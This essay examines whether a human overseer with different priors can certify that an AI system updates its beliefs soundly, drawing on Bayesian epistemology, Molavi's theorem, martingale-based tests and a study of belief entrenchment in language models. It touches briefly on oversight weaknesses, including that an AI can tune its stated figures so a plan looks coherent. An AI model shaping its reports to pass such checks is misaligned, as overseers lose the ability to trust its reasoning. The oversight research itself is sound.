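# Can an overseer with different priors judge whether an AI reasons correctly?

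## Priors, evidence and what an overseer could certify

In Bayesian reasoning, an agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis and uses Bayes' rule to update those probabilities when it receives evidence. The rule does not determine the starting probabilities, or priors, so two agents can apply it correctly to the same evidence and still reach very different conclusions. Philosophers and statisticians have long known this, but it becomes a practical problem when a person has to oversee an AI system whose priors they do not share. Often the overseer is a single user deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which is the setting of *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Can such a person establish that the system updated its beliefs soundly while disagreeing with its conclusion?

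Here, a language model's "belief" is the probability it gives when asked for one, and "updating" is the change in that probability after someone adds evidence to the prompt. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how far language models shift towards their users' opinions, borrows this usage from behavioural economics. It doesn't require assuming that a model has convictions.

### A drug and a liver test

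Suppose a company wants to know whether a new drug damages the liver. An AI system puts the probability at 50%. The overseer, a physician who has seen many new drugs turn out harmless to the liver, puts it at 10%. These are their priors, the probabilities they hold before seeing a piece of evidence. Then a laboratory test comes back positive. Both accept that the test has an 80% chance of being positive if the drug damages the liver and a 20% chance if it does not.

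That pair of figures is a signal model, an agent's view of how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. Statisticians call each figure a likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* explains this as the degree to which a hypothesis predicts the data. Updating depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4.

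Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

The AI starts at odds of 1 to 1, multiplies by 4, and arrives at 4 to 1, or 80%. The overseer starts at 1 to 9, also multiplies by 4, and arrives at 4 to 9, which is 4 chances in 13, or about 31%. These are their posteriors, the probabilities they hold after taking the evidence into account. Neither has made a mistake. The gap between their probabilities has grown from 40 to 49 percentage points, although they read the test in the same way. The AI's odds are still nine times the overseer's, as they were before the test.

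Writing out the same calculation in full shows what a prior contains. Before the test, the overseer's beliefs cover four possibilities: harmful drug and positive test (0.08), harmful and negative (0.02), harmless and positive (0.18), and harmless and negative (0.72). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes updating as setting every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero and scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. A positive test excludes the two negative cases, leaving 0.08 and 0.18. The probability that the drug is harmful is therefore 0.08 out of 0.26, again about 31%.

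So a full prior consists of all four numbers and includes the signal model. Two physicians can agree on 10% and still disagree about what a positive test means. One who suspects a contaminated reagent that makes a positive result equally likely whether or not the drug works has a likelihood ratio of 1 and stays at 10%. Another, who is convinced that the laboratory has swapped its labels, has a ratio of one quarter and drops to just under 3%. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a set of graduate lecture notes, works through a similar drug example in which a favourable result raises the agent's belief only if the agent thinks the signal is right more often than wrong.

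People behave this way, at least roughly. In experiments reported in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants raised their belief in a claim when a reliable source made it and lowered it when an unreliable source did. An overseer who saw only the claim and the two opposite reactions might easily conclude that someone had updated in the wrong direction.

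### What a report of 90% leaves open

Suppose the overseer does not know the AI's prior, the test comes back positive, and the AI reports 90%. The AI could have reached that number in several ways.

| Prior | Chance of a positive test if harmful / if harmless | Likelihood ratio | Sound posterior | Verdict on a report of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 / 0.2 | 4 | 80% | Overreaction |
| 69% | 0.8 / 0.2 | 4 | 90% | Sound |
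| 50% | 0.9 / 0.1 | 9 | 90% | Sound |
| 10% | 0.81 / 0.01 | 81 | 90% | Sound |

The report alone is consistent with every row. Agreement is no more reliable a guide than disagreement, because an error can produce agreement too. Liang gives the standard medical example, in which a condition affects 1% of people and a test is positive for 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not, so the likelihood ratio is 19. After a positive result, the chance of illness is still only about 16%. Readers who jump to 95% have neglected the base rate, treating the likelihood ratio as the answer and ignoring the prior. If the physician in the drug example had made this mistake, she would have gone from 10% to 80% and agreed exactly with the AI.

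An overseer can ask the AI for its prior. *BASIL* elicits a language model's prior, computes the posterior that prior implies, and compares it with the model's stated posterior. This comparison is only as reliable as the stated probabilities, which *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) checks against the model's choices. If a model's actions track the truth more closely than its stated probability can explain, no rational agent could both hold that probability as its real belief and act as the model does. Even truthful probabilities provide limited evidence about whether the AI updates correctly. *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) proves that a record of beliefs rarely rules out sound updating when the signal model is unknown.

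### Four things to certify

Saying that an AI "reasons correctly" may mean that its beliefs are consistent with each other at one moment, that it updates them soundly, that it starts from a reasonable prior and signal model, or that its conclusions are accurate. An AI can meet one of these standards and fail another more easily than people tend to assume when they talk about good judgment.

Coherence at a single moment is the easiest property to check. Suppose an agent gives a 75% probability to the drug being harmful and 30% to its being harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these figures to show what is wrong with such beliefs. If the agent treats its probabilities as acceptable prices, it will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the drug is harmful and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is harmless. It then loses $5 whatever happens. An overseer can catch this error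 without any view on whether the drug is harmful. But coherence at each moment doesn't show that an AI responds correctly to evidence. An AI that moves from 50% to 90% on a likelihood ratio of 4, when it should move to 80%, is coherent both before and after the change. An AI that stays at 50% whatever the tests show is also coherent.

Sound updating means revising beliefs by Bayes' rule from one's own prior and signal model, whether or not these are good ones. It requires coherence, because the rule needs proper probabilities. Someone who starts with a 0.1% probability that the drug is harmful will be at about 0.4% after a positive test, and will have updated perfectly. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* attributes the persistent belief that the 2020 US presidential election was rigged, even after many courts had thrown out the lawsuits, to Bayesian updating from strongly skewed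 priors. That may be right, but the unchanged belief is weak evidence for it, because people would also have kept the belief if they had ignored the rulings or if their signal model had treated the courts as part of the conspiracy.

Language models' errors can come from their priors or from their updating. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed models the results of flips of biased coins. The models often began with biased expectations but broadly followed Bayes' rule as flips accumulated, and the remaining deviations came mainly from poor priors rather than flawed updates. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found errors mainly in the updating when it tested models on simulated scientific discovery. The models received hypotheses, priors and evidence in the prompt and correctly reconstructed the likelihoods and Bayes' rule, but then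 made numerical errors. Their final success rates fell at least 30% short of those achieved by exact Bayesian calculation, though the gap narrowed considerably when the models could reason at length before answering. The researchers could locate the fault in the updating because they had supplied the priors themselves, which an overseer in the field can seldom do.

Without knowing a model's prior, it is hard to tell whether the model is updating incorrectly. In one task of *BayesBench* (2026), models see up to 100 coin flips and predict the next one after each. Their predictions usually move in the right direction, but larger models frequently become too confident and push towards 0 or 1. They are too confident compared with an agent that starts with every possible bias of the coin equally probable. After seven heads in ten flips, that agent gives the next head a probability of 67%. An agent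 that expected a heavily loaded coin, one landing heads either 5% or 95% of the time, would say almost 95%, and it would also be updating correctly. This is an odd prior for a coin, and overreaction may well be the better explanation for the models' predictions, but choosing between the two explanations requires a judgment about priors. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable pre-trained models update more consistently with the theorem, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether their priors are reasonable.

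Philosophers disagree about whether a prior must meet any standard beyond coherence, and so about whether an overseer would have anything more to certify. Subjective Bayesians, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, permit every coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also want freedom from bias, which they take to require, roughly, spreading probability evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise. The subjective view has the uncomfortable consequence of permitting priors on which seeing a hundred black ravens makes the next raven less likely to be black. Objective Bayesians have trouble deciding which possibilities to count. An even split between "harmful" and "harmless" gives the AI's 50% chance of harm, while an even split between severe damage, mild damage and none gives 67%. In practice an overseer would look for a track record. The physician's 10%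 has one, based on all those harmless drugs. The AI's 50% may reflect only a lack of information, or it may reflect what happened to animals given a closely related molecule, and the overseer couldn't tell which from the number alone.

A bad signal model can do more damage than a bad prior, because more evidence may make things worse. Suppose the drug is harmless, but a laboratory fault makes 60% of tests positive. The AI keeps using its signal model of 0.8 and 0.2, which is now misspecified, meaning that it doesn't match how the evidence is produced. Every positive multiplies the odds of harm by 4 and every negative divides them by 4. After 50 tests, with 30 positive and 20 negative, the AI has moved from even odds to about a million to one in favour of harm, even though each update was correct given its signal model. Liang presents the general theorem, which Berk proved in 1966: in the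 long run, beliefs concentrate on whichever of the hypotheses under consideration comes closest to predicting the true frequencies. Here that hypothesis is harm, because 60% is closer to 80% than to 20%. The AI won't notice the problem either. A rate of 60% fits neither hypothesis, but an agent that considers only these two and is certain of the test's error rates can't conclude that its signal model is wrong.

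A judgment can be accurate, meaning close to the truth, by luck. If the drug turns out to be harmful, the AI that overreacted and said 90% was closer to the truth than one that updated soundly to 80%, and the careful physician at 31% was furthest from it. If the drug is harmless, the order reverses. Since one case is weak evidence about the method, it is better to judge forecasters on many cases, for instance by calibration, which means that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other values. But a forecaster can be calibrated while ignoring evidence about individual cases. If one new drug in ten harms the liver, someone who answers 10% for every drug and never reads a laboratory report is calibrated.

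When answers come quickly, a long record of accurate forecasts would satisfy most overseers, and they would not need to examine the AI's priors. But many questions people ask AI systems take years to resolve. Finding out whether a drug harms the liver after ten years of use takes ten years, and regulators cannot wait that long to decide whether to approve it. The AI's prior is also hard to judge directly, because developers train these systems on far more text than any overseer has read, and a prior that looks eccentric may rest on evidence the overseer has never seen. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the general task as scalable oversight, which means evaluating and steering a more capable system with substantially fewer resources, even when the overseer cannot reproduce its reasoning. Sound updating is an appealing standard here because an overseer could in principle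 certify it without sharing the AI's prior or waiting for outcomes. However, the overseer would need to know the AI's prior and signal model, and would usually have to rely on the AI to report both.

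## What a record of beliefs can reveal about updating

An overseer who doubts an AI's report of its own signal model might instead watch how the AI's beliefs change. Economists have found that anyone could learn very little this way, even with far better data than an overseer is likely to have.

### Molavi's theorem

Molavi imagines an analyst who studies a large number of identical agents. The agents share one prior over a set of hypotheses, and each moves to a posterior after receiving its own signal from a common source. Many copies of one AI system, each shown a separate liver test, would come close to this. The analyst sees the prior and the exact share of agents that end up at each posterior, but not the agents' signal model. The analyst therefore asks whether Bayes' rule could have produced these movements under any signal model. It could have for almost any pattern of movements. The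 main restriction is that the agents may not have treated a signal that does occur as impossible.

Molavi proves that the answer depends only on the prior and the average of the posteriors. The record is consistent with Bayes' rule if and only if there is some constant $c$ such that, for every event $E$,

$$\text{average posterior}(E) \le c \times \text{prior}(E)$$

Mathematicians call this uniform absolute continuity of the average posterior with respect to the prior. If the prior gives an event zero probability, the right-hand side is zero, so the average posterior must give it zero too. This part of the condition is ordinary absolute continuity, and it reflects the fact that under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The condition is uniform because the same constant must work for every event, which limits the factor by which the average posterior can exceed the prior.

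With finitely many states, the second half adds no restriction, because the largest of finitely many ratios can serve as $c$. If the prior also has full support (it gives every state positive probability), every record passes. For example, the copies of the AI that starts at 50% on whether the drug harms the liver might all move to 90%, all move to 1%, or split evenly between 99% and 60%. Each of these records is Bayesian under some signal model.

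An overseer could still catch an AI updating incorrectly if it gave zero probability to a reagent being contaminated and then raised that to 5% after reading the laboratory's report. The overseer would need to check for rounding, though, since a reported 0% may be 0.3% rounded down.

An overseer can test a little more when there are infinitely many states. Suppose the question is how many months pass before liver damage appears, and the prior gives 1/2 to the first month, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on. If the average posterior gives month $n$ a probability of $1/(n(n+1))$, it is about 9 times the prior at month 10 and about 2,500 times the prior at month 20. No constant bounds this ratio for every month, so the record is not Bayesian, although neither distribution contains a zero. But if the overseer asks only about "under a year", "one to five years" and "longer", there are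 just three states again, and no record fails the test.

Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, puts the condition more intuitively: the prior must contain a "grain" of the average posterior. In symbols,

$$\text{prior} = \frac{1}{c} \times \text{average posterior} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right) \times \text{some other distribution}$$

This is the same inequality rearranged. If we subtract a fraction $1/c$ of the average posterior from the prior, the result must not be negative anywhere. In the newer paper, the grain condition is sufficient for consistency, and a variant that works with partitions is both necessary and sufficient. In the earlier version, the grain condition itself is both necessary and sufficient, under the added assumption that there is a limit to the factor by which agents underrate the signals they receive.

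### The signal that never came

The proof is a recipe for building the excuse. Consider an AI whose copies all move from 50% to 90%, whatever the laboratory sends them. This looks like plain bias. To make it Bayesian, the analyst supposes that the AI had also expected another signal, which never arrived. The AI gave the signal it did receive a probability of $1/c$ and the missing one the rest. The missing signal would have taken it to

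$$\frac{c}{c-1} \times \text{prior} - \frac{1}{c-1} \times \text{average posterior}$$

With $c = 2$ this is 2 × 50% − 90%, or 10%. So the AI expected to end at 90% half the time and at 10% the other half, which averages to its prior of 50%. These expectations come from an ordinary signal model, in which the signal the AI received had a 90% chance of arriving if the drug is harmful and a 10% chance if it is harmless, a likelihood ratio of 9.

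Other constants give different explanations of the same update. At $c = 1.8$, the smallest constant that works, the AI expected with probability 4/9 a signal that would have cleared the drug completely. At $c = 10$, it expected with probability 90% a signal that would have moved its belief only to about 46%. The record gives no reason to prefer one explanation over another.

Molavi's own example has two states, each with a prior of 50%. A quarter of the agents move to 80% belief in one state, and the rest become certain of it. If the agents thought that only these two signals were possible, the equations have no solution, because both signals raise belief in the same state. The equations can be solved if the agents also expected a third signal. In Molavi's solution, the agents gave this signal a probability of about 44%, and it would have convinced them of the other state.

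A long record can give an overseer good reason to distrust an AI's signal model. If an AI expects to reach 10% half the time but reaches 90% on twenty independent occasions, it has seen something to which it gave a chance of about one in a million. But Molavi's standard, which follows the statistician Leonard Savage, requires only sound updating, which is possible with a bad signal model. An overseer can refuse to accept such a strange signal model, but then a failed test no longer shows whether the model or the updating was at fault.

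Better data would not help much, because Molavi already assumes that the analyst sees beliefs without noise and knows that the agents are identical. Dropping these assumptions only makes it easier to explain away apparent errors. Even a complete list of what the agent would believe after each possible piece of information is not enough. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) proves that almost any such list agrees with Bayes' rule under some account of where the information came from, provided the beliefs respond in a minimal way to the information's content.

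### What stronger assumptions add

An agent that updates soundly expects its future belief to equal, on average, its current one. If it expected the next test to raise its belief from 50% to 60% on average, it should already be at 60%. This is the martingale property. The average weights each possible posterior by the probability the agent gives to reaching it, whereas the analyst sees how often each posterior actually occurs. If the agent is right about how often each signal comes, the two sets of weights match, and the observed average posterior must equal the prior. Economists call this equality Bayes plausibility. Molavi credits Aumann and Maschler, and Kamenica and Gentzkow, with showing that in that case it is the only restriction Bayes' rule imposes.

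An overseer can easily misapply the check that an AI's updated beliefs should average out to its prior. Suppose a drug is harmful, and many copies of an AI start at 50% that it is. Each copy sees a separate test with the agreed error rates. Four-fifths of them get a positive result and go to 80%, and one-fifth get a negative result and go to 20%. Their average is 68%, although every copy has updated soundly with correct likelihoods. The average is above 50% because the AI expected a positive result half the time, but a harmful drug produces one four-fifths of the time. To get an average of 50%, the overseer would have to pool many drugs, half of them harmful. A failed check may therefore mean only that the prior did not match the mix of cases.

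An AI can also pass this test while making errors. Suppose we pool the drugs properly, and the AI moves from 50% to 90% after a positive result and to 10% after a negative one, when the right figures are 80% and 20%. It moves a third further than it should every time, yet its average is still 50%. *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2024) includes this kind of proportional overreaction among the biases an agent could have while correctly predicting the distribution of its own posteriors.

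In Molavi's account, Shmaya and Yariv (2016) assume less. The agent may be wrong about how often signals come but must be right about which signals are possible, so a record can't be explained by a signal the agent expected but that never came. The prior then has to lie inside the range of the posteriors. With two states, some agents must move up and some down, unless nobody moves. The proportions do not matter. Suppose all agents start at 50%, then nine in ten go to 90% and the tenth goes to 40%. They could still be updating correctly, because they might have expected to reach 90% only one time in five, and a fifth of 90% plus four-fifths of 40% is 50%.

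| Record, starting from 50% | Any signal model allowed | Agent right about which signals can come | Agent right about how often each comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All go to 90% | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Nine in ten go to 90%, one in ten to 40% | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Half go to 90%, half to 10% | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

The condition in the middle column is reasonable for a laboratory test that can only be positive or negative. It is much harder to defend when the evidence is a document or an argument, because nobody can list in advance every document the AI might have read. Even where the condition is reasonable, it excludes little. Bohren and Hauser point out that common models of overreaction, partisan bias and confirmation bias all satisfy it.

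Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, instead ask for a plausible explanation of why the agent's signal model differs from the one it was told. In their explanation, the agent doesn't fully trust its source. It gives weight $\tau$ to the stated likelihoods and $1-\tau$ to an alternative, and applies Bayes' rule to the mixture. Suppose the AI gives 90% weight to the laboratory's figures of 0.8 and 0.2, and 10% to the possibility that a contaminated reagent gives positives half the time whatever the drug does. The mixed likelihoods are 0.77 and 0.23, so a positive result raises its belief from 50% to 77% instead of 80%.

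An overseer can test this explanation by changing what the AI is told. Suppose the laboratory describes a positive result as very rare, with chances of 0.8% and 0.2% under the two states. The likelihood ratio is still 4, so an AI with complete trust would still go to 80%. The distrustful AI goes only to about 52%, because contamination now explains the result much better than the stated test does. People also seem to react to rarity. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed (2026) in which making a signal proportionally rarer under both states changed average posteriors. Under their account, however, the AI's belief after a positive result should not depend on how the laboratory divides the remaining probability between "negative" and "inconclusive", since neither of those happened. If it does, incomplete trust of this kind cannot be the explanation.

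### Choices in place of stated beliefs

Stated probabilities may be inaccurate, so an overseer might prefer to look at what the AI does. In the simplest setting, an agent receives signals and repeatedly names the state it thinks most likely. Deb and Renou (2021) report a result by Shmaya and Yariv that every sequence of answers is consistent with Bayesian updating if there are no restrictions on the information.

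The analyst can do better by knowing the agent's payoffs. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) describes a chief executive who can invest in a project in two rounds. Investing in both gains 2 if conditions are good and loses 2 if they are bad. Investing in the first and then pulling out loses 1 either way, so doing nothing would have been better. A competent executive could still do this if good news was followed by bad news. The pattern becomes suspicious only in a large group of firms, where at most two-thirds can rationally invest and pull out. The first round has to look worthwhile when firms pay for it, and a gain of 2 for one firm in three just covers the loss of 1 for each of the other two.

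Sometimes no information could justify even a single choice. In another of De Oliveira and Lamba's examples, a firm bets on one of two technologies and earns 5 if it picks the right one and 3 if it picks the wrong one. It may wait for information, but waiting shrinks its earnings by a factor $\delta$. Tossing a coin now earns 4 on average whichever technology is better, while waiting earns at most $5\delta$, so no information could justify waiting if $\delta$ is below 0.8. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that whenever no information can justify a sequence of actions, there is a single rule for deviating from it, based only on what the agent has done so far, that does better along that sequence in every state and never does worse elsewhere. To apply this to an AI system, the analyst has to know the system's utility function, and few overseers would claim to know that.

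Deb and Renou don't need to know agents' preferences because they compare agents who share a prior and see the same evidence. Suppose two employers read the same applications, and each invites a candidate if the probability of high productivity is above that employer's threshold. The employer with the lower threshold should then invite everyone the other invites. If each invites a candidate the other rejects, no pair of thresholds can explain their choices. This reasoning also applies to two parties with different priors, as long as each keeps the same prior from case to case, because a lower prior has the same effect as a higher threshold. So if an AI flags one drug and clears another, while the overseer does the opposite on the same evidence, their priors can't be the whole explanation. Either they interpret the evidence differently or at least one of them is updating unsoundly, but we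 can't tell which from their choices alone. The comparison requires shared evidence because, if each party may also have private information, any pattern of choices is consistent with sound updating.

### Asking for the plan in advance

All the excuses so far rely on expectations that nobody asked the agent about beforehand. Bohren and Hauser show what changes when someone does. They distinguish an agent's updating rule, which gives its posterior after each signal, from its belief forecast, which gives the probability it assigns to each posterior it may reach. Some signal model accounts for both if and only if the forecast averages to the prior and the posteriors the agent thinks possible are the ones its updating rule can produce. They call the second condition "no unexpected beliefs".

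When both hold, there is essentially only one signal model that fits, and it is easy to calculate:

$$P(\text{signal} \mid \text{hypothesis}) = \frac{P(\text{signal}) \times P(\text{hypothesis} \mid \text{signal})}{P(\text{hypothesis})}$$

Suppose the AI gives a 50% probability that the drug is harmful and a 50% probability that the test will be positive. It says it would raise its probability of harm to 90% after a positive result and lower it to 10% after a negative one. These beliefs imply that the AI puts the chance of a positive result at 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5, or 0.9, if the drug is harmful, and the same calculation gives 0.1 if it is harmless. The overseer can therefore work out the AI's signal model without asking for it directly, and compare it with the laboratory's figures of 0.8 and 0.2.

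Now suppose the AI says it would move to 90% after a positive result and to 20% after a negative one. Its expected posterior is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20%, or 55%, but its present belief is 50%. No signal model is consistent with these beliefs, because by the formula a harmful drug would give a positive result with probability 0.9 and a negative one with probability 0.2, and these add up to 1.1 rather than 1.

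The AI would also accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. Before the test, it sells a ticket that pays $100 if the drug is harmful, at a price of $50, which it considers fair. It also bets $35 at even odds that the result will be positive, which it considers fair too. After the test, it buys the ticket back at its new fair price, losing $40 on the ticket if the result is positive and gaining $30 if it is negative. Once the $35 bet is settled, the AI has lost $5 in either case.

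As with incoherence at a single moment, an overseer can catch this error whatever their own prior.

Asking the AI beforehand what it expects to believe after the test also helps with an AI that always goes to 90%. If it admits that it expects to reach 90% whatever the test shows, its plan is already incoherent. If it claims to expect 10% half the time, the overseer can compare that prediction with later results, using statistical tests of the martingale property. Noor and Yang mention related work by Fudenberg and Lanzani (2026) on when an agent's forecasts of the signals themselves are consistent with Bayesian learning.

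The overseer should ask what the AI will believe after each result, as well as how likely it thinks each posterior is. Bohren and Hauser note that when there are many possible signals, a given updating rule is compatible with many different forecasts, and having no unexpected beliefs becomes a mild requirement. But an AI that said it would believe 80% after a positive result and then reports 90% has departed from its plan, however many other results were possible. The departure may be justified if the laboratory's report also contained something the plan did not cover, such as a note about the reagent, so the plan has to describe everything the AI will see.

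Rounding could explain the gap between 50% and 55% if the AI rounds its figures to the nearest five percentage points, but not if it rounds to the nearest point. An AI that knows the rule can also choose its last number to fit the others. Having said 50%, 0.5 and 90%, it can work out 10% with simple arithmetic. A coherent plan is therefore weak evidence of sound updating until the results come in and the AI follows it.

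## Testing whether belief changes are predictable

An overseer usually has a record of an AI's beliefs but no plan that the AI stated in advance. Researchers have therefore used the record alone to look for belief changes that someone could have predicted from the earlier beliefs, as a sign of bad updating. This approach rests on the martingale property, which is that the expected value of an agent's future belief, calculated with the agent's own current probabilities, equals its present belief.

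But the property doesn't limit what anyone else should expect. In the drug example, the AI starts at 50% and will move to 80% or 20%, depending on the test. It gives each result an even chance, so its expected future belief is 50%. The physician, who starts at 10%, gives a positive result a probability of only 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%. She therefore expects the AI to end at 0.26 × 80% + 0.74 × 20%, or about 36%. She can predict that the AI's belief will fall by an average of 14 percentage points, even though the AI updates perfectly. The AI expects her belief to rise from 10% to about 17%.

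Anyone who knew the truth could also predict how a belief would change on average. In an example from *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded to show a five one time in five instead of one in six. If it is loaded, a five raises her probability to about 11.8%, but four throws in five show another number and mislead her, lowering it to about 9.6%. Her probability after one throw averages 10.06%, so someone who knew the die was loaded would expect it to rise slightly.

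A record of beliefs also reflects what actually happened, whatever the AI expected. Molavi shows that the observed average posterior must equal the prior only if the agent is right about how often each signal occurs, and any test that uses observed frequencies depends on the same condition.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn the martingale property into a test that requires no knowledge of the evidence. They measure how much an agent changes its mind by the sum of the squared changes in its belief, which they call movement. They measure uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the agent gives to the hypothesis. Uncertainty is largest when $p$ is 50% and zero when $p$ is 0% or 100%. For a sound updater with a correct prior and signal model, expected movement equals the expected reduction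 in uncertainty.

Their example is a person who watches two tosses of a fair coin and reports the probability that both will land heads.

| Tosses | Reported probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four sequences are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. The initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, also 3/16, and none remains at the end. Revealing the same facts in a different way would change the individual paths but not this average.

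The proof takes one line of algebra. If a belief moves from $p$ to $q$, then

$$\text{movement} - \text{uncertainty reduction} = (2p-1)(p-q)$$

By the martingale property, $q$ equals $p$ on average, so the right-hand side averages to zero. Its average is positive when beliefs tend to drift back towards 50%, which is the tendency the test measures. The test has no power when a belief starts at 50%, because $2p-1$ is then zero. An AI that jumps from 50% to 90% whatever the laboratory sends would pass on that step. The overseer could catch it only later, by adding the true answers to the record and finding that too many of the 90% beliefs ended at zero.

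Sometimes one record is enough to raise suspicion. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of accumulating movement above about 2.07. An AI that swung six times between 20% and 80% would exceed this. There is no matching lower limit, because a belief can reach certainty in tiny steps for good reasons. If a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, each day without one slightly raises his chance of winning. The upper limit depends on beliefs being probabilities. If the AI instead reports the expected number of patients harmed, any path could be likely under some stream of information.

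Overreacting to evidence and neglecting the base rate both produce too much movement. Underreaction and confirmation bias, which Augenblick and Rabin model as giving the prior too much weight, usually produce too little. In their simulations with 100 belief records, the test detected a mild overreaction 62% of the time. The best of the rival tests, which look for correlations between successive belief changes, detected it 14% of the time.

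They also simulated an agent that updated correctly but started at 60% when the correct prior was 50%. The test flagged it only 6% of the time, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. They suggest that this insensitivity to the wrong prior may be an advantage for researchers who care more about reasoning than priors. However, 60% is close to the point where the test loses its power. Suppose a system says 90% about claims that are true 60% of the time, and then learns the answers. Its average movement is 0.33 and its average uncertainty reduction is 0.09. It moves almost four times as much as it should, so it seems to overreact severely, although its only fault is an overconfident prior.

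### Forecasters, baseball and betting

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteer forecasters, who reported and revised their probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Random noise in the reports probably doesn't explain the excess, since the noise would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for reports near 50%. The excess also seems to be a personal trait. Among forecasters who made more assessments than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. This is good evidence that something was wrong with the forecasters' beliefs, but the fault could be in their starting beliefs rather than in how they revised them, since a habit of starting out overconfident would also persist.

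Forecasts on the baseball website Fangraphs have the opposite problem. After each play, the site's algorithm estimates a team's chance of winning from the results of past games that reached a similar situation. Across 11,753 games, its probabilities moved about 7% less than its uncertainty fell. Augenblick and Rabin offer several explanations, one of which is that the algorithm ignores information from earlier in the game. Suppose a team always wins after leading 2–0 but wins only 75% of games in which it leads 2–1. An algorithm that uses only the current score drops from 100% to 75% when the opponent scores, although the earlier 2–0 lead guaranteed a win. Augenblick and Rabin still describe the Fangraphs algorithm as well calibrated, so the test can find faults in a sequence of forecasts that a calibration check would miss.

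Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came closest to passing. Over about 286,000 sporting events, the probabilities implied by the odds moved 4.6% too much, and the excess fell to 1.2% after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. This may mean that individual errors cancel out in markets. But errors can also cancel out in the test, because overreaction in some situations can offset underreaction in others and leave an average that looks Bayesian.

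### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the same property to language models. They were looking for what they call belief entrenchment, a tendency to update in favour of whatever one already believes. Their measure comes from a linear regression over many questions:

$$\text{change in belief} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{prior belief} + \text{error}$$

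The Martingale Score is the slope, $\beta_1$. If the slope is 0.1, a model that starts at 80% will on average move 4 percentage points further up than one that starts at 40%. If the martingale property holds under the frequencies in the data, the slope should be zero, apart from chance variation.

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. Some, from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, asked about future events. Others came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. The rest asked whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They did so with no special instructions, an instruction to think critically, or an instruction to argue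 only for their existing belief.

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instruction and domain had a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for peer review and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. These figures are for a single reasoning step, so the effect could build up over a long chain. Telling models to think critically made little difference, with an average score of 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no instruction. All three negative scores came from peer review when the instruction was to argue only for the model's existing belief, which is odd, because He and colleagues wrote that instruction to produce entrenchment. Debate gave more mixed results. On forecasting questions, 12 of its 18 scores were negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

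The language models' beliefs drifted away from 50%, whereas the human forecasters' beliefs drifted back towards it. When prior beliefs average 50%, a positive Martingale Score is equivalent to too little movement in Augenblick and Rabin's test. However, the forecasters were reacting to years of news, while the models received no new outside evidence as they reasoned. All six models date from before the summer of 2025. DeepSeek R1, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others, but He and colleagues did not study such training systematically.

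The score may also measure the beliefs of the judge, GPT-4o, rather than those of the model being tested. He and colleagues used a judge instead of asking the models for probabilities, because language models often report their confidence badly. GPT-4o was told to act as an "independent third-party observer" and give its own probability for the answer, before reading any of the reasoning and again after each step. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer throughout and takes five paragraphs to explain why. A cautious judge might start at 55% and climb towards 90% as it reads, and its probabilities would show a change of mind that the model never had.

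He et al. think judge bias is a very unlikely explanation, because other judges broadly agreed with GPT-4o. The correlations with GPT-4o were about 0.75 to 0.78 for three other language models, and 0.88 and 0.72 for two people who each rated about 20 problems. This is decent evidence that different readers respond to the text in similar ways, but it doesn't show that their responses match the beliefs of the model that wrote it.

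### A score of 3 without a mistake

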